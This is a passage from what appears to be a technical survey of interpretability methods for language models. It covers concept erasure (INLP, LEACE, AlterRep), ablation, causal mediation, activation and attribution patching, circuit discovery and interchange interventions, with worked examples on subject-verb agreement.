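2. Subtract from each state h its component along the classifier's direction w. If w has length one, h becomes h − (w · h)w. Every state now scores zero, which makes this classifier useless.
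3. Train a new classifier on the altered states. It often still beats chance, because several directions can carry the same property.
4. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors it scores as zero, hence the name. For example, a probe for plural subjects with direction w = (0.6, 0.8) gives the state h = (3, 1) a score of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6w = (1.56, 2.08) gives the erased state (1.44, −1.08), which has a score of zero and tests what the model does without the property. Subtracting the same amount again gives the *reflected* state (−0.12, −3.16), which has a score of −2.6. The probe now predicts "singular" as strongly as it predicted "plural" before, so this state tests what the model does with the opposite value.

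Thirty-five rounds of INLP on word vectors reduced a linear classifier's accuracy in predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network trained on the same altered vectors still reached 85.0%. INLP therefore removes only what a linear classifier can read, although Rocchetti and Ferrara, in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, describe it as completely removing information.

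### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased a property from the last layer's hidden states and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. This method leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas CausaLM retrains BERT to forget a concept.

They added two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, because any large deletion may harm a model. The second gives the model the correct label as extra input after the erasure and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage. The table below gives results for BERT on predicting hidden words. Its accuracy before any change was 57.0% for the first three properties and 57.7% for the others, which came from a different dataset.

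| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Words correct after erasure (%) | After random removal (%) | After erasure, with label returned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 820 | 71.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 20.5 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 675 | 78.3 | 6.0 | 24.7 | 59.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 240 | 84.4 | 33.3 | 54.6 | 66.5 |
| Named entities | 95 | 90.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 | 60.4 |
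| Start of a phrase | 35 | 85.5 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 83.2 | 56.2 | 57.3 | 60.8 |

The clearest positive result is for the 12 parts of speech. Erasing them lowered BERT's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by about two. Accuracy fell most for function words. It fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In one sentence, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate". The first row of the table is uninformative because BERT's hidden states have only 768 dimensions, so removing 820 directions leaves nothing.

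By contrast, a probe could identify phrase boundaries accurately, but erasing them hardly affected BERT's word predictions. When BERT could see the word it was predicting, as in most probing studies, its accuracy rose slightly after phrase starts were erased, from 94.0% to 94.2%. In that setting, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.085) across the six properties between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase boundaries show that a probe can succeed on information that the output layer does not need.

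This holds only for the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues erased phrase boundaries from earlier layers, predictions of hidden words worsened most for layers 5 to 7. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and then keep them without using them further. Erasing parts of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read them accurately only near the last layers.

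### Whether the two conclusions conflict

Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes find features a network uses, while Elazar and colleagues concluded that a high probe score doesn't imply the network uses the feature. These conclusions are compatible because Giulianelli and colleagues studied one property, grammatical number, in a task that depends on it, while Elazar and colleagues rejected a general rule and still found that BERT uses parts of speech. The two studies would conflict only if they had found opposite results for the same property, model and measure of behaviour.

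How important a property appears can depend on which predictions are measured. Correcting the subject's number barely affected the LSTM's general word predictions, so if Giulianelli and colleagues had measured only those, as Elazar and colleagues did, number might have looked unimportant. The small effect of erasing phrase boundaries could likewise hide a large effect on one construction. Elazar and colleagues compare the improvements they saw after some erasures to the improvement in the LSTM, but the similarity is superficial because the LSTM's edit supplied the correct answer, while erasure only removes information.

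In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by starting with a behaviour that requires the property. A model needs the subject's number to choose reliably between "goes" and "go", so erasing an encoding of number that the model uses should make it choose wrongly more often. They erased number from BERT with INLP and found that BERT relies on a linear encoding of it, in separate subspaces for nouns and verbs.

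An ordinary probe can miss the separation between these subspaces. Lasri and colleagues also trained a single linear probe on nouns and verbs together, and it reached the maximum score. If nouns encode number along one direction and verbs along another, a probe can use the sum of the two directions for both. Its success would then suggest a shared encoding that the model doesn't use. They also traced how number information passes from noun to verb by erasing it at one place and measuring the effects elsewhere.

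### Reflection and relative clauses

Erasing a property shows whether a model needs it, but not whether the model uses it correctly. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, tested this with a method called AlterRep. It uses INLP to find several perpendicular directions that carry a property, then sets the state's score on all of them to the same sign. If N is the part of h that remains after erasure, the two edited states are

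h⁺ = N + α Σ |w · h| w  and  h⁻ = N − α Σ |w · h| w

where the sums run over the directions w, and α sets the strength of the edit. With α = 1 and the single direction from the example above, h⁻ is the reflected state (−0.12, −3.16).

They applied AlterRep to sentences such as "The skater that the officers love ___ happy". The missing verb is outside the relative clause and must agree with "skater". Editing BERT's state at the gap to encode a position inside the clause should make "are" more likely, because a verb there would agree with "officers". Editing it to encode a position outside the clause should make errors less likely. Neither edit should affect agreement when both nouns have the same number or the sentence has no relative clause. To find the directions, they used only past-tense sentences, where most English verbs do not show number, so the edit was unlikely to change number directly.

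Most of these predictions held in layers 5 to 8 of BERT-base. Encoding the wrong position raised the probability of an error by up to 14 percentage points. Encoding the right one lowered it by at most 2 points, but the average probability of an error was only 8% before the edit. Among sentences that BERT originally got wrong, the reduction reached 16 points. The edits caused no significant change in sentences where the clause should not matter, and editing random subspaces did not produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, but less strongly. Probes could read the clause boundaries accurately from every layer, but only edits to the middle layers affected the verb in the way grammar requires.

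This is better evidence than a drop in overall accuracy, which could come from damage to the model. Damage is unlikely to raise errors after one edit, lower them after the opposite edit and leave errors on other sentences unchanged.

### When a probe's direction includes other properties

All these edits assume that the direction a probe finds represents the intended property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this assumption can be false even under ideal conditions. In their setup, the concept and the features needed for the model's task occupy separate coordinates, and the concept's coordinates alone are enough to predict it perfectly. A probe may still use the task coordinates, because many classifiers place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If a task feature correlates with the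 concept label among those examples, using that feature as well increases the distance.

Suppose that in the earlier example the first coordinate encodes number and the second encodes tense. The right direction for number is (1, 0), but because of a correlation in the training data, the probe learns (0.6, 0.8). Erasure then turns (3, 1) into (1.44, −1.08). Almost half of the number signal remains, and the tense coordinate has changed sign. If the model now predicts words less well, a researcher may wrongly blame the loss of number. Further rounds shorten the vector without repairing the mistake, and in this example a second round would leave (0, 0).

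In experiments on four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that INLP removed more of the task's own features the more strongly those features correlated with the concept. When they applied it to a classifier that didn't use the concept, the classifier either started using it or became less accurate. They conclude that amnesic probing is unreliable for the same reason. Amnesic probing's second control partly addresses this problem, because returning the label for number should not make up for lost information about tense. But the control involves retraining the output layer, which may learn to compensate in some other way.

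### Erasure in a single step

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection can replace INLP's many rounds. The projection removes the direction between the average states of two classes. It hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the nearest neighbours of other words less.

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, shows that a linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average hidden state differs between classes. A linear function's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average hidden state, so if the class averages are all the same, the classifier gives every class the same output on average. If the error measure is convex, as cross-entropy is, variation around that output cannot lower the expected error.

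There are many ways to make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the states least in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the states. W rescales and rotates them so that every direction has the same variance, P selects the directions that covary with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. If the property has only two values and the covariance matrix Σ is invertible, the formula reduces to

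r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the two class averages. The formula needs no training rounds, only averages and covariances.

A small example shows the difference from INLP. Suppose the first coordinate of a state is the sum of a signal for number, which is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and another feature, b, which is either 1 or −1. The second coordinate is b alone.

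| Number | Original state | INLP, round 1 | INLP, round 2 | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Plural | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Singular | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Singular | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

INLP's first classifier uses the difference between the coordinates, which separates the classes perfectly. After INLP removes that direction, a threshold along the remaining diagonal still classifies three of the four states correctly, so a second round removes the diagonal too, leaving nothing. LEACE subtracts exactly the signal for number and keeps b.

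When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, its method removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. The methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses parts of speech, because INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In the earlier example, the hidden state has one coordinate for the subject's grammatical number and another for that of the nearest noun. The average state is the same whether or not the two nouns differ in number, so LEACE would change nothing, yet a non-linear layer could compute perfectly whether they differ. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses this limit by erasing along the gradients of a neural-network probe, but *LEACE* conjectures that hiding a concept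 from every non-linear classifier without other damage is generally infeasible.

The guarantee also applies to the dataset as a whole, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes from erasure within each class of a task. For example, the average states for men and women might be equal over all biographies but differ among biographies of nurses, so a linear classifier could still predict gender within that group. LEACE also does not separate a concept from its correlates. If plural subjects occur more often in the past tense, the average states for singular and plural subjects also differ in tense, and LEACE must remove that difference too.

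### Backup encodings and unfamiliar states

Erasing a property may have no effect even if the model uses it, because the model may keep a second copy that the edit misses. Elazar and colleagues found evidence of this in BERT with unmasked words. They erased part of speech from one layer and trained new probes on the later layers. When they erased it from any of the first seven layers, the new probes' accuracy was only 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers had evidently made part of speech linearly readable again, from non-linear traces or from other words. For similar reasons, Ravfogel and colleagues advise caution about negative results from AlterRep.

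*LEACE* uses *concept scrubbing*, which erases the property at each layer in turn and fits each eraser to states that earlier erasers have already altered. In LLaMA 7B, scrubbing part of speech raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect. An older method, which ignores correlations between features, raised the error to 3.24, so the choice of eraser strongly affects how important a property seems.

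In Pythia 6.9B, LEACE raised the error from 0.64 to 3.57 bits. Predicting each token from its overall frequency, without context, gives an error of 2.66 bits. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should not do worse than that, so scrubbing must have caused other damage.

One possible cause is that the edited states are unlike any the model normally produces, so later layers may respond to them unpredictably. AlterRep's main experiments used α = 4, which would turn the example state (3, 1) into (−4.8, −9.4), more than three times as long. The concern remains even though the real edits changed only eight directions in a 768-dimensional space and other values of α gave similar trends. It also applies to interventions that don't use probes. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) warn that the choice of replacement value strongly affects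 which components appear to matter. Editing random directions is only a partial control, because two edits of the same size can differ in how unnatural their results are.

### Measuring the reliability of an edit

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a trade-off. A more powerful edit may change the target property more completely, but it may also do more collateral damage, which makes a change in behaviour hard to attribute. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) turns these two concerns into scores. *Completeness* is how thoroughly an edit changes the target property. *Selectivity* here means how little the edit affects other properties, which is not the same as Hewitt and Liang's measure. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

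reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 has a reliability of 0.45, well below their ordinary average of 0.6, so a high score on one cannot fully make up for a low score on the other.

No method in the comparison was reliable at every layer. Non-linear edits did better in early and middle layers, and linear edits did better in later ones. Edits that change a property's value were far more reliable than edits that remove it, and the more reliable methods had larger effects on the model's behaviour. These findings favour changing a property's value, as Giulianelli and colleagues, Tucker and colleagues and AlterRep do, over removing it, as amnesic probing does. They also suggest that when removing a property has a weak effect, the edit may have been poor, and the model may still use the property.

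A method from May 2026 dispenses with the probe. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, take the gradient of the model's own output. To change a subject from singular to plural, they move the hidden state in the direction that most increases the margin

logit("are") − logit("is")

At the last layer, this direction is the output weights for "are" minus those for "is". A step chosen only to raise the logit for "are" can raise the logit for "is" even more. For example, if the weights are (1, 0) for "are" and (2, 1) for "is", a step of (1, 0) raises the logit for "are" by 1 and the logit for "is" by 2. In tests on Llama 3 8B and Pythia 70M, the method was consistently more reliable than earlier ones.

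This method avoids the errors of a badly trained probe and is useful for controlling a model, but it is a weaker test of use. In the earlier methods, the researcher defines an edit without reference to the verb and then checks whether the verb changes. Here the researcher defines the edit as whatever changes the verb, so the change is not evidence that the model uses the subject's number. Showing that it does requires separate evidence that the edit altered number and little else, so the completeness and selectivity scores are especially important for this method.

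### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three criteria for calling a hidden state a representation of a property. The state must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property.

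The third criterion, that a representation can be wrong, separates representation from mere correlation. Smoke is a sign of fire but can't misrepresent it, whereas a road sign can point the wrong way and send drivers down the wrong road. A hidden state misrepresents grammatical number if it encodes "singular" for a plural subject and the model produces a singular verb as a result.

A probe can test for information and erasure can test for use, but testing for misrepresentation calls for an edit to the opposite value. For example, when AlterRep edited BERT's representations to encode a verb as inside a relative clause, BERT tended to make the verb agree with the noun in that clause. Giulianelli and colleagues found a case in an LSTM that arose without any edit. In sentences where the LSTM chose the wrong verb, probes decoded the wrong number more often than the right one after the attractor.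 This could have been the probes' mistake, but correcting the state at the subject led the LSTM to choose the right verb in some of these sentences, which suggests that the error was in the state itself.

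## Intervening on neurons, heads and layers, from 2019

An edit guided by a probe starts from a property that the researcher has chosen and labelled. From 2019, researchers also started from a model's existing parts, such as single units, attention heads and layers. They altered these parts one at a time and recorded which alterations changed the output.

### Two number units in a recurrent network

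In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) examined an LSTM with two layers of 650 units. They *ablated* each of the 1,300 units in turn, setting it to zero, and measured how often the network still gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. The test sentences followed fixed patterns, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. In the table, a dash marks a fall of less than 10 percentage points.

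| Words before the verb | Intact network (%) | Without unit 776 (%) | Without unit 988 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boys near the car" | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| "The boy near the cars" | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| "The boys near the cars" | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| "The boy near the car" | 99.2 | – | – |
| "The boy" or "The boys" | 100 | – | – |

Units 776 and 988 were the only ones whose removal consistently reduced accuracy to about chance when the subject and the noun nearest the verb differed in number. Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones, so the network would depend on unit 776 after "The keys to the cabinet".

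Ablation shows that the verb depends on these units, but not what they do. Lakretz and colleagues therefore followed their activity from word to word. An LSTM unit stores a value C and updates it at each word:

Cₜ = fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜC̃ₜ

The forget gate f and the input gate i are numbers between 0 and 1. When f is near 1 and i is near 0, the unit keeps its old value instead of taking the candidate value C̃. The input gate of unit 988 opened for a singular subject and then mostly closed, while the forget gate preserved the stored value until the verb. Unit 776 did the same for plural subjects.

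To find what controls these gates, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict each word's depth in the syntax tree from the activity of all units. They used this probe only to pick out candidates, the units with large weights. One of them, unit 1150, stayed active from the subject to its verb, even across an embedded clause, and dropped immediately afterwards. It had exceptionally strong connections to both number units, positive to their forget gates and negative to their input gates, so the number units kept their values for as long as unit 1150 was active. Three units and the weights between them therefore explain long-distance agreement.

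Removing any single unit did not lower accuracy on easy sentences, because at least ten other units also encoded grammatical number. These units switched to the number of each new noun, so after "The boys near the car" they encoded singular, which is wrong for the verb. Removing all ten together lowered accuracy on easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of the same size. Lakretz and colleagues would have found no number units if they had tested only easy sentences and removed one unit at a time.

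### Total and indirect effects

*Causal mediation analysis*, a method from statistics, measures how much of the input's influence passes through a unit, which a fall in accuracy does not show. In its standard example, a drug acts on a disease directly but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease, which makes it a mediator. In a language model, the change of input corresponds to the drug, and an internal unit to the aspirin.

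If m is a chosen measure of the output, such as P(are), then

total effect = m(original input) − m(changed input)

indirect effect = m(original input) − m(original input, with the mediator set to its value on the changed input)

Sources differ on the sign of the effect. The formula in Mueller and colleagues uses the order given here, but a diagram in the same article reverses it. With this order, an effect is positive when the change lowers the measure.

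Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.80 after "The keys to the cabinet" and 0.10 after "The key to the cabinet". The total effect of making the subject singular is a drop of 0.70. To measure one unit's indirect effect, researchers run the model on the plural phrase but give the unit the value it had on the singular one. If the probability of "are" falls to 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, or 64% of the total.

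The *direct effect* comes from the opposite experiment, which changes the input but holds the unit at its original value. If P(are) then falls to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.50, and the direct and indirect effects add up to 0.95, more than the total effect of 0.70. The two must add up to the total in a linear model but need not in a neural network, so we can't conclude that the other parts of the model account for the remaining 36%.

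The share also depends on the measure. If "is" takes all the probability that "are" does not, the same experiment gives three different answers:

| Measure | "keys" | "keys", with one unit changed | "key" | Indirect effect as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(are) | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 64% |
| logit("are") − logit("is") | 1.39 | −0.62 | −2.20 | 56% |
| P(is) / P(are) | 0.25 | 1.86 | 9.00 | 18% |

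*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that such choices can change what researchers find in real models. For instance, Gidi and colleagues found that languages shared attention heads more consistently when the score measured the contrast between two verb forms than when it measured only the logit of the correct form.

### Gender bias and agreement in transformers

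Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this method to language models. After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio is 13.1. They define effects as relative changes in this ratio, so the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. Using 17 templates and 169 professions, they found average total effects between 97 and 225 in five sizes of GPT-2, compared with 0.12 in a GPT-2 with random weights.

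They then replaced neurons at the profession word, where "neuron" means any number in a hidden state. In GPT-2 small, replacing 4% of the neurons matched the effect of replacing all of them, and more than half of these were in the word embeddings or the first layer. This concentration partly follows from the experiment's design, because giving "nurse" the whole embedding of "man" is the same as changing the word.

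Neurons also had a far larger effect together than separately. In GPT-2 small, replacing them all at once had an effect of 112.3, while their individual effects added up to only 4.0. Measuring effects as a ratio exaggerates such differences. If each of ten neurons doubles the ratio, their separate effects add up to 10, but their joint effect is 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023. However, Vig and colleagues report that their findings held under other measures.

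The experiments on attention heads used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation shows whom the pronoun refers to. They replaced each head's attention weights with the weights it had when "she" was changed to "he". In GPT-2 small, replacing the weights of ten of the 144 heads had as much effect as replacing them all. In every size of model, the sum of the heads' separate effects was within about 11% of their joint effect.

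In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied the same approach to verbs. They tested five sizes of GPT-2 and two other transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet, using 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. They changed each input by replacing a singular subject with its plural, or the reverse. When the verb directly followed its subject, total effects in GPT-2 ranged from 1,000 to 5,000. The effects were larger when an adverb separated the subject and verb, and smaller when a phrase with another noun did.

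In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the indirect effects of the most influential neurons grew towards the top layer when the verb directly followed the subject. When even one word came between them, the effects peaked at the embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Finlayson and colleagues infer that the models use one mechanism when the subject and verb are adjacent and another when they are separated.

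There may be a simpler explanation. Vig and colleagues replaced neurons at the word they had changed. If Finlayson and colleagues did the same, the top layer could affect the verb only when the subject was the last word of the prompt. At any earlier position, the effect must be zero because no attention head remains above the top layer to carry its output to the verb.

Their results on overlap do not have this problem. At one late layer of GPT-2 Medium, the sets of influential neurons overlapped more for grammatically similar structures. Attention heads gave no consistent results. This would be expected if the intervention replaced only attention weights, as in the gender study, because a head can give "key" and "keys" the same weight and still pass on different information.

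### Activation patching and its gradient approximation

Later studies usually call this kind of replacement *activation patching*. The model runs once on a clean prompt, once on a corrupted prompt that differs in the property of interest, and once more on one of the two prompts, with a component's activation replaced by its activation from the run on the other prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions. *Noising* puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the component is necessary. *Denoising* puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether the component is sufficient.

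Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose that two heads both signal a plural subject and that either signal is enough to produce "are". Noising one head changes nothing, because the other still works, while denoising one restores "are" completely. If both signals are necessary, noising either head has a large effect and denoising either has none.

Patching every component separately requires a run for each. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of the output measure. If a is a component's activation on the original input and a′ its activation on the changed one, then

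indirect effect ≈ ∇m(a) · (a − a′)

According to *AtP* (2024), this takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many components there are. But like TCAV, it extrapolates from an infinitely small step. Suppose that moving the unit in the earlier example a fraction t of the way to its new value lowers P(are) by 0.9t − 0.45t². The full move lowers it by 0.45, but the gradient predicts a drop of 0.90, which is more than the original probability.

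*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found errors of this kind. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were about twice the true size on average. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to the quadratic term, the 0.45t² in the example, and computes a correction for it. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) attributes 80% of the error in GPT-2 to four components, so patching those four exactly removes much of the error.

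### An agreement circuit in Gemma

A *circuit* is a set of components, with the connections between them, that accounts for one behaviour of the model. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, worked out the main parts of a circuit for agreement in Gemma 2B, using pairs of sentences that differed in the number of the subject:

1. They patched the hidden state at each word and layer. In early layers, the verb depended on the state at the subject. From layer 13, it depended on the state at the last word before the verb.
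2. They patched the attention and feed-forward outputs. Attention in layer 13 carried the information across, and feed-forward parts from layer 13 upwards then acted on it.
3. They patched single heads at the last word. Head 7 of layer 13 had the largest effect.
4. They multiplied each component's output by the output weights for the two verbs, which gives its direct contribution to the logits. In the feed-forward part of layer 13, neuron 2069 contributed most.
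5. They compared the head's output with the neuron's input weights. The product was positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones, and the neuron accordingly raised the logits of plural or singular verbs.

The same head and neuron played these roles in Spanish. The head's output varied mainly along one direction, which separated singular from plural subjects. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this direction in English, and adding it to the head's output on Spanish sentences, or subtracting it, switched the predicted verb between singular and plural.

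The first three steps show which parts of the model the behaviour depends on, which no probe can do. But patching alone does not show what a part encodes. A head that matters when "keys" replaces "key" might carry grammatical number, the presence of a final "s" or the identity of the noun. The evidence for number comes from the last step and from the transfer to Spanish, where the words are different.

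Patching can also test whether a grammatical category corresponds to one mechanism. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, compared seven constructions with a displaced phrase, such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" is the object of "liked". In Pythia 1B, the same few middle-layer heads mattered in all seven. They found no common mechanism across eight constructions with words like "any", which normally need a context such as negation or a question.

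### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Automated methods search for circuits in a network of all possible connections. The best-known, ACDC, repeatedly removes the connections that change the output least when patched, until only the important ones remain. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this process finds a unique circuit. They applied ACDC to five Pythia models on a copying task, completing a repeated sequence of tokens, and varied how common the tokens were.

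The 75 circuits differed in structure, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only for rare tokens also improved performance on common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement had similar results. So finding different circuits is weak evidence that a model uses different mechanisms.

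They also found that a common way of testing circuits is too lenient. It keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the search rejected, and this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Units with several functions and components that compensate

A single unit may respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that fires for both plural nouns and comments in Python code. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a unit in Gemma 3 that was among the 1% most responsive to grammatical errors for 52 of 67 English constructions. The most responsive units for different kinds of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other constructions, which could reflect a common representation of features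 such as number. It is much harder to say what a unit shared by 52 constructions represents, and removing it may disturb many computations.

Ablation can also miss an important component because others make up for its loss. In the LSTM, several units carried grammatical number at the same time. A later component may also change its behaviour when an earlier one is ablated. Suppose that one head adds 2 to the logit of "are", and that a second head adds nothing normally but 1.5 when the first is ablated. Ablating the first head then lowers the logit by only 0.5. Comparing this figure with the head's direct contribution of 2 would reveal the compensation. Makou and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) on such backup behaviour, and suggest that it helps to explain why ACDC finds different circuits. When two paths can replace each other, small differences in the data may decide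 which one the search removes.

### The choice of replacement value

Researchers may set a component to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another prompt, or they may add random noise. These interventions can have different effects. In Gemma, neuron 2069 is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. Setting it to zero removes the signal for number, while replacing its value on a plural subject with its value on a singular one reverses the signal. Setting it to its average removes the signal only if the dataset balances singular and plural subjects. If most subjects are singular, the average will itself favour singular verbs.

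Zero can also mean different things in different units. Unit 988 in the LSTM stores a negative value for a singular subject and blocks the input for a plural one, so zero is probably close to its normal state with plural subjects. This would explain why ablating the unit affects only singular subjects.

A matched prompt is usually the best source of replacement values, because the component produces such values in practice and the two prompts differ in little besides the property under study. Zeroing a unit with several functions removes everything it carries, and using values from a matched prompt reduces this problem. Patching one component in an otherwise unchanged run may still create an unnatural combination of values.

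### Variation between inputs

An indirect effect is usually an average over many prompts, and the individual values can differ widely. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed exact effects for the connections in GPT-2 small on two tasks other than agreement. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean for these exact effects, and often exceeded the mean for estimates from attribution patching.

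If the unit with an indirect effect of 0.45 varied to the same degree, effects between about 0.2 and 0.7 would be common. Méloux and colleagues describe this as instability, but some of the variation may be informative. Unit 776 in the LSTM matters much more after "The boys near the car" than after "The boys", and an average over both would hide the difference. Such variation also doesn't make the average unreliable. With a standard deviation of half the mean, 50 independent prompts give a standard error of about 7% of the mean.

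Circuit selection is more fragile, because small changes in the scores can move a connection across the threshold. Méloux and colleagues repeatedly resampled their prompts and built a new circuit each time with a refined form of attribution patching. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the connections found in either, below the 80% that the researchers tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The choice of replacement value also mattered, since different strengths of random noise led to different circuits.

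Circuits can be stable across variants of a method and still explain the model poorly. In a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, seven variants of the method produced fairly similar agreement circuits, more similar than those for the other two tasks. But when run alone, each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about three quarters of the prompts.

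## Matching a subspace to a concept by swapping activations, from 2021

Patching shows that an output depends on some part of a model, but not what that part represents. In *causal abstraction*, a researcher first writes down an algorithm that the model might be following, naming a variable for each intermediate result, and then tests whether some part of the model plays the role of each variable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order "what-then-where".

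### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might first compute S = x + y and then add z. To test whether the network does the same, a researcher picks a location in it that may hold S and proceeds in three steps:

1. Run the algorithm on a *base* input, (1, 2, 3), but give S the value it has on a *source* input, (4, 5, 6). S is now 9, so the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
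2. Run the network on the same base input, but replace the activations at the chosen location with those from the source input.
3. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

The second step is an *interchange intervention*. The operation is the same as activation patching, but here the algorithm predicts the exact result. An output of 6 would mean that the location has no effect, and an output of 15 would mean that it also carries z.

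*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. If it is 100% for every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network on those inputs. Mueller and colleagues treat this accuracy as a test of a hypothesis the researcher already has, unlike methods that search for an explanation. The score needs a baseline because a location with no effect can still score above zero. For example, if the variable is the number of the subject, and the two subjects have the same number in half of the pairs, the verb should stay the same in half of the swaps, so a location with no effect scores 50%.

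Geiger and colleagues also built a small network to show how a probe can mislead. Its three hidden units hold x + y, x + y + z, and z, and the output copies the second unit. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first unit. But swapping that unit's activation leaves the output at 6, when it would change to 12 if the network used the unit to compute the sum.

In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues used BERT and an LSTM, both trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences contained several quantifiers and negations, such as "every baker eats no bread". The proposed algorithm compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results up a tree. BERT was right on 88.5% of new examples and the LSTM on 46.3%. For each variable in the tree, the researchers tried swaps between all pairs of 1,000 examples and looked for the largest group within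 which every swap agreed with the algorithm. The groups were substantial for most variables in BERT and much smaller in the LSTM. Probes found the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location tested, even after subtracting accuracy on a control task, but swaps succeeded at only a few.

This is good evidence that swaps distinguish between locations better than probes do, but weaker evidence that BERT learns the algorithm on its own. The training data included the matching phrases as separate examples with their own labels, and without those examples BERT's accuracy fell to 54.5%. Choosing the largest consistent group after seeing the results also makes the match look better than it would on fresh examples.

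### Distributed alignment search

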